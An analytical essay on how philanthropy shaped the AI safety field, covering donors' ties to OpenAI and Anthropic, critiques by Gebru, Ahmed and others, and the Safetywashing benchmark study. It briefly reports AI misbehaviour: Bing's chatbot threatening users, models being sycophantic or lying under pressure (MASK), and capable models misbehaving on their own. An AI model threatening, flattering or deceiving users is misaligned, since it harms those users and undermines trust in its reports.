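The recent figures are hard to reconcile. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year and estimates that this is about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. By Transformer's count, Coefficient had given the field more than $205 million in roughly two years. At that rate, it would have provided between a seventh and a quarter of the 2024 total, yet it describes itself and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the funding. The main funders gave only about $80 million in 2023, and a rise of at least fivefold in one year is hard to believe. Coefficient was probably using a broader definition of the field, or knew of donors who don't publish their grants.

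The number of funders has grown. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts five grantmaking bodies launched since the start of 2023. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* mentions larger grants from newcomers such as the Navigation Fund. That fund belongs to Jed McCaleb, who also made his fortune in technology, by developing the Ripple and Stellar cryptocurrencies.

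### What came with the money

Patrons gave AI safety an audience and a network as well as money. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes Thiel as a public advocate who lent the institute credibility. He joined its advisory board and took part in its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in 2006, where academics and futurists discussed machines more intelligent than people. Around the same time, the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to more people like Thiel.

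Tallinn's case shows how an introduction could lead to a donation, and then to further introductions. He was still a sceptic in March 2009, when he met Eliezer Yudkowsky for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. The meeting persuaded him, and through MIRI he then met many AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, who later led Anthropic. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind and joined its board, which gave him a say inside a leading AI company years before most governments took any interest.

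Later funders paid to train newcomers and bring them into the profession. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. Coefficient has also paid for scholarships and career changes. A newcomer can therefore take a course, find a mentor and join a research group, all funded by the same donor.

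The social ties are just as close. METR, which tests AI models, has hired people from Coefficient and other EA funding and recruitment groups. It began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings, mostly in London and the Bay Area. An independent researcher told Transformer that recruiting someone he already knows is much quicker. Academics also marry and hire one another, but their fields usually have several unrelated funders, so someone who falls out with one can apply to another.

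Coefficient acknowledges disadvantages to relying on Good Ventures. Good Ventures sometimes declines projects that Coefficient finds promising, and Coefficient cites some conservative policy groups as an example of a poor fit. Coefficient also admits that it was slow to expand technical safety grants as AI improved. When one funder is so large, its preferences and mistakes leave gaps across the whole field. Many grantees now want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budget, and Coefficient advises more than 20 other donors who give significant amounts.

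### Donors who also backed the laboratories

In 2017 Good Ventures gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy wanted a role in how OpenAI handled safety and governance, as News 24's *Dustin Moskovitz d’Asana est optimiste sur l’IA mais préoccupé par les risques* recounts. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five others, and Karnofsky now works there.

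Moskovitz could not profit from the OpenAI money, which was a grant, but the Anthropic money was an investment. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, but *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces his statement to the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested. Moskovitz was also a board observer, so he could attend meetings but not vote.

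In 2022, Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's next funding round through his trading firm, Alameda Research. The round raised $580 million, about 18 times what the FTX Future Fund granted to AI safety. Tallinn invested again. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* cites *Forbes* estimates that Tallinn put about $60 million into Anthropic altogether and that his remaining stake was worth $15.6 billion when the company went public in November 2026. His fund had given AI safety charities about $53 million, roughly as much as he invested in Anthropic.

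Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", meaning investors with no interest in safety. People familiar with the 2021 investment say he did not expect a profit. By 2023 he thought the plan had failed, because the companies he had backed would not support a pause. He has acknowledged the contradiction in funding a technology he fears. His reasoning is consistent with the evidence, and so is the critics' view that the people warning about AI had a stake in it, since he invested in AI companies while warning about the technology.

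In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson's statement to the *New York Times*, reported in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But the amount the non-profit can give away still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

### Anthropic's wealth in 2026

Anthropic's stock-market debut valued it at about $1.5 trillion and created a new group of potential donors much richer than the old ones. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the commitments by how firm they are. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company will match with about $53 billion. The seven founders have promised 80% of their own equity, or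 $112 billion at the initial share price, but according to the company's filing, they can withdraw the promise and have not decided who would benefit.

Charities had received very little of this by late November. Most shareholders cannot sell their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders cannot sell theirs for up to a year. The Public Benefit Fund has no published timetable. Anthropic's other commitments in 2026 came to about $440 million: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in non-profits, $50 million for Bay Area charities, and $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last, which is political spending rather than charity, is close to AI safety. There is no public total of what individual employees have already given.

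Even so, a small fraction of the new money could transform the field. One per cent of the Public Benefit Fund would match the highest estimate of all AI safety philanthropy in 2024. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, since employees may prefer global health or animal welfare. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one EA conference in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Donor advisers such as Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy are well placed to direct the employees' gifts.

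Some likely recipients would also be reviewing the company that made their donors rich. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in the company, and METR is an obvious candidate. Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to such groups. Groups that want to halt AI development expect much less money. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone can't prove that motive, but Coefficient's many ties to Anthropic will make the accusation hard to dispel.

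## What do AI ethics researchers say the money did?

Gebru and her allies complain that rich people decided which worries about AI grew into a field with jobs, conferences and government attention. They seldom accuse donors of dictating results to researchers. Critics often make four claims without separating them: the money determined which risks researchers studied, gave a small unelected group power over policy, built a closed system of knowledge, and spread the donors' ideology. Some of these claims have good evidence, but the rest have little.

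### Which risks people studied

In late 2022, Gebru argued in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that AI safety money was helping to cause the harms it was supposed to prevent. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote, and billionaires who feared an AGI apocalypse or hoped for an AGI utopia had funded organisations that promised to build AGI safely, including OpenAI. After OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020, other companies raced to build larger ones. By her account, the models produced hateful text and disinformation, image generators followed, and companies removed safety features to avoid falling behind.

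Gebru also pointed to what the movement's rich backers had paid for. Anthropic had raised $704 million, mostly from effective altruists. Effective altruism (EA) grants supported recruitment at leading universities, and EA groups were teaching AI safety classes at places like Stanford. A workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, named the FTX Future Fund as its sponsor and advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards, which was more than Gebru had seen in any discipline. Her example of a better approach was Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that makes software for the Māori language and licenses its data so that Māori people benefit first.

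Gebru's funding facts are mostly correct. Her Anthropic total matches the company's first two large rounds, although she dated both to 2021 and the second came in 2022. Her argument that the money drove the race is weaker. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, so OpenAI no longer depended on donors by the time GPT-3 appeared. Two of her other examples of careless releases, Meta's science model Galactica and Stability AI's image generator, came from companies that were not founded to make AGI safe. If ordinary companies were releasing similar systems at about the same time, competition for profit explains a good part of the race. Gebru could answer that OpenAI started the race and might never have existed without people who feared AGI, which is possible but conjecture.

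The narrower claim that donors shaped what people in AI safety worked on is easier to defend. It is probably true, since one foundation supplied about half of the field's philanthropic money in 2022. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the dangers of AI before most of the donors arrived, and the ambition to match human intelligence is much older. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a 1955 proposal as an early statement of that ambition. John McCarthy, who co-wrote the proposal, took credit for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation, as the UCLA researcher Shazeda Ahmed recounts in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. So patrons influenced AI long before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. The claim about research priorities would be weaker if researchers who lost EA funding went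 on studying the same risks, or if comparable subjects grew just as fast without rich backers.

Gebru's account also suggests that money was not the only cause of her hostility. She told Truthdig that she disliked effective altruism as soon as someone described it to her, more than ten years earlier. Using data to decide where to give struck her as abstract and remote from the people around her. Later, an acquaintance returned from an EA conference and told her that Peter Thiel had urged the audience to save the world by working on AI. The acquaintance then gave her the longtermist argument about future people, which Gebru thought ridiculous. When OpenAI launched in 2015, she was so angry that she wrote herself a letter about it.

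At that stage she could still ignore these people. They were on the fringe, she said, and many AI researchers laughed at them. Then they came to lead the funding and the best-known companies, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. In her case, money seems to have turned an existing dislike into a professional grievance.

### Power over policy

The pause letter of March 2023 warned against leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and her three co-authors on the language-model paper "Stochastic Parrots" rejected the letter but agreed with that line. In a statement that DAIR (2023) published, they added that academics enjoying an AI boom shouldn't make the decisions either, because most of them depend on Silicon Valley for money. They gave no figures for this. They wanted people already affected by AI to have a say, such as migrants who face automated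 border controls, workers traumatised by filtering a model's output, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers.

They wanted the law to make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their systems produce. They also supported the letter's call for watermarks, so the two sides' demands overlapped, but they objected to who had set the agenda. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, who included the Musk Foundation.

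Ahmed told Overthink that AI safety advocates had persuaded officials to worry about individuals buying enough computing power to make biological weapons. She said a recent US executive order had drawn on the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national emergencies, to deal with such dangers. In her view, this took time officials could have spent on more ordinary regulation. Civil society advocates complained to her that AI safety had a monopoly on the future, because its advocates had sold an attractive utopia while its critics were busy describing present problems. Ahmed also thinks fear of China adds to AI safety's influence in Washington. In *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she describes a community that keeps renewing its own sense of urgency, largely out of fear that an authoritarian rival will build AGI first.

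The executive order is weak evidence that AI safety had captured policy, because it also directed agencies to act on discrimination. SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic harms, is equally mixed evidence. One of its sponsors was the donor-funded political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it after much of the industry opposed it.

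Hinton and Bengio are another difficulty for this claim. Gebru accepts that neither belonged to the movement, and politicians listened to them largely because of their scientific reputations. She told Truthdig that Bengio had suddenly become a "doomer" after talking to Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark's organisation ran on donors' money, but if she is right, he still had to persuade Bengio.

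People the donors funded gained access to officials, and the money probably helped. Any claim about how different policy would have been without it is conjecture. A proper test would compare what the funded groups asked for with what governments enacted, including cases where the groups lost. The critics mostly rely on individual examples instead.

### A closed system of knowledge

The most detailed evidence about how AI safety works as a community comes from *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and four colleagues, who were then at Princeton. They began the paper in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund and the people who did AI safety work. They describe these people as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. An epistemic culture is the set of practices the group uses to decide what it knows. The sociologist Karin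 Knorr Cetina developed the idea of epistemic cultures by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, who work and settle disputes very differently.

They mainly argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other in AI safety, because the same activities draw people in, teach them what matters and produce the claims that bring in the next group. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings on web forums about making such models safer. One day she realises that the community that shaped her main decisions is also influencing companies, journalists and governments.

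They studied four sites where this happens, starting with career advice and web forums. 80,000 Hours, an EA career service, ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Ahmed recalls that it presented AI safety as neglected on the grounds that everyone was working on ethics and nobody on extinction. She thinks AI safety is no longer neglected, given how much money has arrived. The service's job board sent people to OpenAI and Anthropic, and later to Microsoft and the British government. Newcomers read the same few books before joining in on the forums.

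The second site is forecasting, in which members of the community attach dates and probabilities to events such as the arrival of AGI. Ahmed told Overthink that the community also has its own polling organisations, which give journalists and officials figures on how many people expect AI to kill everyone. She wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster in three to five years would say when that time had passed. She was speaking in 2024, so the earliest of those forecasts can be checked in 2027.

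Ahmed objects that researchers define alignment so loosely that it is hard to show that a system has become safer. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, test a particular machine in the conditions where people will use it. In a companion project that Princeton CITP describes, she and her colleagues studied what people who work on alignment actually do. She found most of her interviewees earnest, and some did not consider themselves effective altruists. She values some of the field's practical work, such as attempts to mark text as machine-written, but doubts that this work needs a story about saving the world.

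The last site is prize competitions. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, by Beckstead, introduced a typical one, run by the FTX Future Fund. It offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about AI, or that a panel of expert forecasters found informative. FTX went bankrupt before anyone could collect, and Beckstead advised entrants to save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. A critic could fairly object that the donor chose the question, the judges and the size of the prizes. But the donor was also offering large sums for reasons to change its mind, which would be unusual if it were trying to buy agreement.

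Ahmed thinks that AI safety's ideas would not have reached the public so quickly without hundreds of millions of dollars. She does not think that AI safety corrupted the institutions it used. Older causes also have their own foundations, think tanks and polls, and she told Overthink that AI safety was using them as they were designed to work.

The study supports the claim that the network is tight and self-reinforcing, as do the funding and social ties described earlier. Its evidence that the network is closed is weaker, because researchers who start from one donor's grants will tend to find people who know that donor. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine AI ethics or other neighbouring communities in depth, so they cannot say whether AI safety is more inward-looking than other young fields.

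Serious disagreement within the field or ideas coming in from outside would count against the charge. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 experts. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is a misaligned AI taking over, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected and concluded that outsiders may underestimate how divided the field is. This is useful evidence, but the sample is small, and insiders can argue fiercely with one another while ignoring everybody else. Roytburg and Miller found that about half of the published authors in their study had used both fields' vocabularies. That is better evidence of openness, but it leaves out the forums and preprints where critics think the problem is worst.

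Some people in AI safety take the warning seriously. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits Ahmed and colleagues with showing the risk of a monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation, but notes that they proposed no minimum standards for research. It recommends that safety researchers publish their materials and document their attempts to break models, so that outsiders can check the results.

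Other critics think that companies have done more than philanthropists to close off debate. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. That issue of the online journal *First Monday* carried both Ahmed's study and the TESCREAL paper. The Stochastic Parrots paper is evidence both for and against this claim. Google tried to stop its employees from putting their names to it, but FAccT, a computer science conference, published it.

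The journalist Karen Hao takes the argument further in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI. She compares AI companies to colonial empires, partly because they employ or fund so many of the scientists who might otherwise judge them. She has said it is as if oil companies paid most climate scientists. Her criticism is mainly about corporate salaries and research budgets, and it would apply even if AI safety had never had a rich donor.

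### The donors' ideology

Gebru and Torres make the most ambitious claim, that the pursuit of AGI and the fear of it come from one ideology that appeals to rich people. Torres was a longtermist for years. In a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises, the two trace the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to Anglo-American eugenics. They began using the acronym TESCREAL because they kept having to explain that the same person belonged to several movements, and the lists made the draft unmanageable.

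The seven movements are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists favour using technology to enhance people radically, and Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves until they far surpass us, and cosmists hope to spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Gebru and Torres explained to Truthdig how they connect the seven in four steps.

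AI ethics researchers start by tracing these movements back to early eugenicists, who wanted to change the human stock over many generations by influencing who had children. Some of those eugenicists also developed transhumanism, which aimed to go beyond humanity altogether. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to alter people directly, and supporters later hoped for something similar from nanotechnology and AI. The modern transhumanist movement formed around these hopes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the other movements grew out of it or alongside it.

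The next step in the argument is that the movements share members. Bostrom, the main example, took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru adds that members of the different movements attend the same conferences.

They argue that the movements share a vision in which people become digital, live for ever and colonise space. Torres cites an estimate that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, compared with 1.3 billion now in severe poverty. Someone who wants to maximise total value will therefore care most about AGI, because it could secure or destroy that future. Compared with the loss of 10⁵⁸ lives, even the worst disasters of the twentieth century look small, and so do the harms that AI ethics researchers study.

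Gebru counts rich backers of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Musk and Thiel, as part of the bundle. She calls it a "secular religion" that suits them because it doesn't require them to stop being billionaires or treat their workers better, and it holds that humanity needs their intelligence and money. She says the ideology would let Musk regard a large racial discrimination case against him over his workers' conditions as a minor matter. She makes the same point about the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom told Hao that he had lost his family because of the job.

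Gebru and Torres conclude that AI safety is part of the race to AGI and cannot act as an outside check on it. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of a machine that is supposed to do everything.

Each step can be true and the conclusion still false. The overlap in people and funders is well established for a core group around Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the EA organisations. The genealogy is less useful, because an idea's origin doesn't show what the people who hold it now believe, or whether it is correct. Gebru and Torres also allow for many exceptions. Torres says that a longtermist need not be a utilitarian, and Gebru says that people in some of the later movements need not be transhumanists. They think all seven movements share a habit of maximising some quantity, but that is a loose basis for a single ideology.

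Critics of the paper often call this guilt by association. To show how coldly rationalists think, Torres cites Yudkowsky's puzzle about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get an eyelash in the eye. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that academic ethics is full of repugnant thought experiments, because philosophers use them to find where intuitions and principles conflict. Posing one is not evidence of cruelty. Torres also has better evidence, such as leading longtermists' approving citations of Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. Those citations are fair grounds for criticizing the people who made them, but little reason to criticize a young engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities.

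Gebru and Torres's answer to this, according to Globaia's guide to their paper, is that they are criticising the ideologies behind the race to AGI. Not everyone associated with a movement holds all of its views, and many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it also means readers can't use the acronym to infer what a particular researcher believes or what a particular grant is for.

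The bundle also contains people who disagree about almost every practical question. Accelerationists want AGI as soon as possible, while Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone. Torres replies that both want the same technological utopia and differ mainly in how likely they think disaster is. Bender and Hanna take a similar position in *The AI Con*, arguing that both groups overrate the machines. Yudkowsky's career fits Torres's reply fairly well, since he looked forward to superintelligence before he feared it. But whether a technology will kill everyone is an important disagreement, and it leads the two sides to opposite policies. It is also hard to say what would refute the theory if both enthusiasm and terror count as evidence for it.

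A related objection is that some of the people Gebru criticizes want AGI stopped. In *Robots are Racist*, a hostile commentary on one of her talks, Pirate Wires complains that she portrays men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. Gebru answers with the example of Musk, who she told Truthdig predicts an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company, and then starts his own. She said he announced xAI the day after signing the pause letter. He actually announced it in July, but he had registered the company earlier in the month he signed, which supports her argument even more strongly. But Musk is an unusual case, since Yudkowsky and the campaigners at PauseAI have no AI company to promote.

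Ahmed suggests a more modest version of the argument. She told Overthink that people who want to stop AI until proper safeguards exist are not particularly well funded. If so, donors may have preferred safety work that lets companies keep building, which would fit Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments in Anthropic. Buterin is an exception, since he gave heavily to the Future of Life Institute and MIRI, both of which have campaigned to pause or halt the most advanced AI. Comparing accepted and rejected grant applications could settle the question, but funders rarely publish their rejections.

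It is also unclear whether the ideology came from the donors or from the people they funded. Musk has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, as Gebru pointed out in Wired. But Yudkowsky converted Tallinn to his views, and Tallinn then paid to spread them. Thiel later turned against the people he had funded, and by 2025 he was attacking Yudkowsky in lectures as an enemy of technology. So the donors did more to select and amplify an ideology they found attractive than to supply it.

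Gebru is less convincing when she says that this ideology doesn't call for billionaires to give to people alive today. EA began by calling for that, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation has spent far more on global health than on AI safety. Some critics consider the poverty work a front. Ahmed recommends research by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a "public" EA concerned with causes such as animal welfare from a "core" EA concerned with AI and transhumanism. But a front would not normally receive most of the money, though Gleiberman may be right about which ideas most interest the movement's leaders.

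A commenter on an EA Forum repost of Gebru's essay thought she was wrong that billionaires had co-opted the movement. The commenter suggested that effective altruists could best disprove her claim by working on the harms she listed, including exploited data workers, pollution from computing and the concentration of power in AI companies. This is a sensible test of the claim about ideology, because donors motivated only by worry about AI would also have reason to fund some of that work.

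## Does AI safety serve the technology industry?

Several of AI safety's main donors owned shares in AI companies, which is one reason critics call the movement an arm of the industry. The movement could help the industry in four ways. Its warnings could advertise how powerful AI products are. Its donors and staff could have helped build the leading laboratories. Its research could make AI products easier to sell, and the laws it supports could shield established companies from new competitors. The evidence for these claims varies so much that each needs to be assessed separately.

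### Do warnings advertise the product?

A warning that a machine might end the world also implies that the machine is extraordinarily powerful. Critics can cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but at first declined to release in full because people might misuse it. Newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to publish, which brought OpenAI much attention. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

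ChatGPT's success is harder to credit to warnings about AI. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Millions of people had tried the free chatbot and liked it before the open letter calling for a pause came out in March and the one-sentence statement on extinction in May.

By 2026, warnings about AI were probably doing the companies more harm than good with the public. In an NBC exit poll at that November's midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it helped (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Jon Ossoff, who won his Senate race in Georgia, mocked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of extinction. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), a campaign-finance researcher said the companies had underestimated how much people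 hated data centres and products that might take their jobs "and maybe kill us all".

However, warnings about AI that frighten voters may attract investors, engineers and defence ministries. Critics have mostly argued that this is plausible, without comparing, for example, how much money companies raised before and after their executives issued warnings. A chief executive who warns about his own product has something to sell, but Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before such products existed, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely.

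### Did safety money and staff build the laboratories?

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the much broader grant of 2017, which came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from what the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI, so arguing for basic research would hardly have restrained it.

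Open Philanthropy also hoped that close ties with a leading laboratory would give work on AI risk more legitimacy. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that OpenAI was instead gaining legitimacy from Open Philanthropy. He reasoned that if the money was not important to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was a public endorsement as a safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

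People still disagree about whether the money was important. Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for the grant, later argued that without it OpenAI would have gone to investors sooner or drawn on the billion dollars its founders had announced. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and watched it raise money repeatedly on a good story and modest results. He hoped the partnership had slowed OpenAI down, but conceded that it is hard to prove what any one board member changed.

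Critics of the grant reply that AI research is partly luck, so more money buys more chances. Suppose that each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI could spend a billion dollars, a breakthrough was almost certain and another $30 million made almost no difference. But OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. If the total was $135 million including the grant, the grant raised the chance of at least one breakthrough from 65% to 74%. The odds are invented, but they illustrate why the two sides disagree. The grant's effect depends on how much other money OpenAI could have found in 2017, which nobody can observe.

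Safety researchers may have helped OpenAI more than safety donors did. Between 2017 and 2020, Paul Christiano worked there on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano wanted a way to teach machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

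In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had done little to speed up the industry. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually anyway. A commenter strongly disagreed. The commenter thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit.

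The commenter and Christiano disagreed less once they compared assumptions. The commenter guessed that total investment in AI that year was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT might have delayed it by one to four weeks. The commenter answered that the investment ChatGPT attracted was perhaps three to five times as dangerous as other AI investment, because more of it went towards AGI. That would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten.

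They also disagreed about the evidence. In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that argued with its users and threatened some of them. The commenter suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that RLHF makes the difference between a viable product and an embarrassing one. The chatbot would be a useful natural experiment if Microsoft had skipped RLHF, but that was a guess. Others in the discussion thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was free and easy to use.

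*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the safety start-up Conjecture, rejects Christiano's defence altogether. It argues that work which advances AI does more damage than it appears to, even if someone else would soon have done it, and that a merely plausible excuse isn't good enough. Gebru similarly complained in Wired that effective altruists were creating a race in the name of safety, but Conjecture shares their fear of AGI.

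The contribution to Anthropic is much clearer. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them at Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried led its first two investment rounds. Two of Bankman-Fried's lieutenants, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested in the second, when Anthropic had around 40 staff.

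Without safety donors, Anthropic would probably have started smaller or become a more conventional company. Few ordinary investors would have put in so much so early on the strength of a plan for safety research. Anthropic might still have found the money elsewhere, since its team had experience building some of the best language models, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested in the first round.

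### Does safety research make products easier to sell?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is both a safety technique and a commercial one, because a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult its users is better behaved and more useful. This overlap makes it hard to distinguish progress on safety from general improvements in AI. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to do so with data in *Safetywashing*, and defined the term as presenting those general improvements as progress on safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, so some of the best evidence for the critics' charge came from inside the movement.

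Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models and twelve standard tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capability and by performance on each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

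| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Expert questions used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
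| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, several well-known safety tests were just more tests of ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half of the safety tests they examined. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores on these tests as an improvement in safety.

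The three main bias tests, which are the safety tests closest to AI ethics, all had low correlations with capability, so a company couldn't expect to improve its scores on them just by building a larger model. But companies can choose to report versions of a test that do correlate with capability. One bias test includes a set of questions with clear answers, which its creators meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Performance on the clear questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, and Google DeepMind still reported it as a measure of safety.

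Ren and colleagues suggested three reasons for safetywashing: work by a famous safety team is automatically labelled safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe ordinary AI research as safety research to please grantmakers. The third reason would mean that the donors' money had helped to disguise work on capability. Ren and colleagues did not measure how often any of this happens. Their correlations concern how test scores change with capability, so they don't show that safety research makes models more capable, let alone increases sales. If a problem disappears as models improve, the obvious conclusion is that safety researchers should work on something else.

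Later studies support the finding that safety often doesn't improve with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which shares several authors with *Safetywashing*, measures honesty separately from accuracy. It compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest under pressure to lie (−59.9%). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 tests by Li, Fung and colleagues, reports early evidence from several of the tests that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

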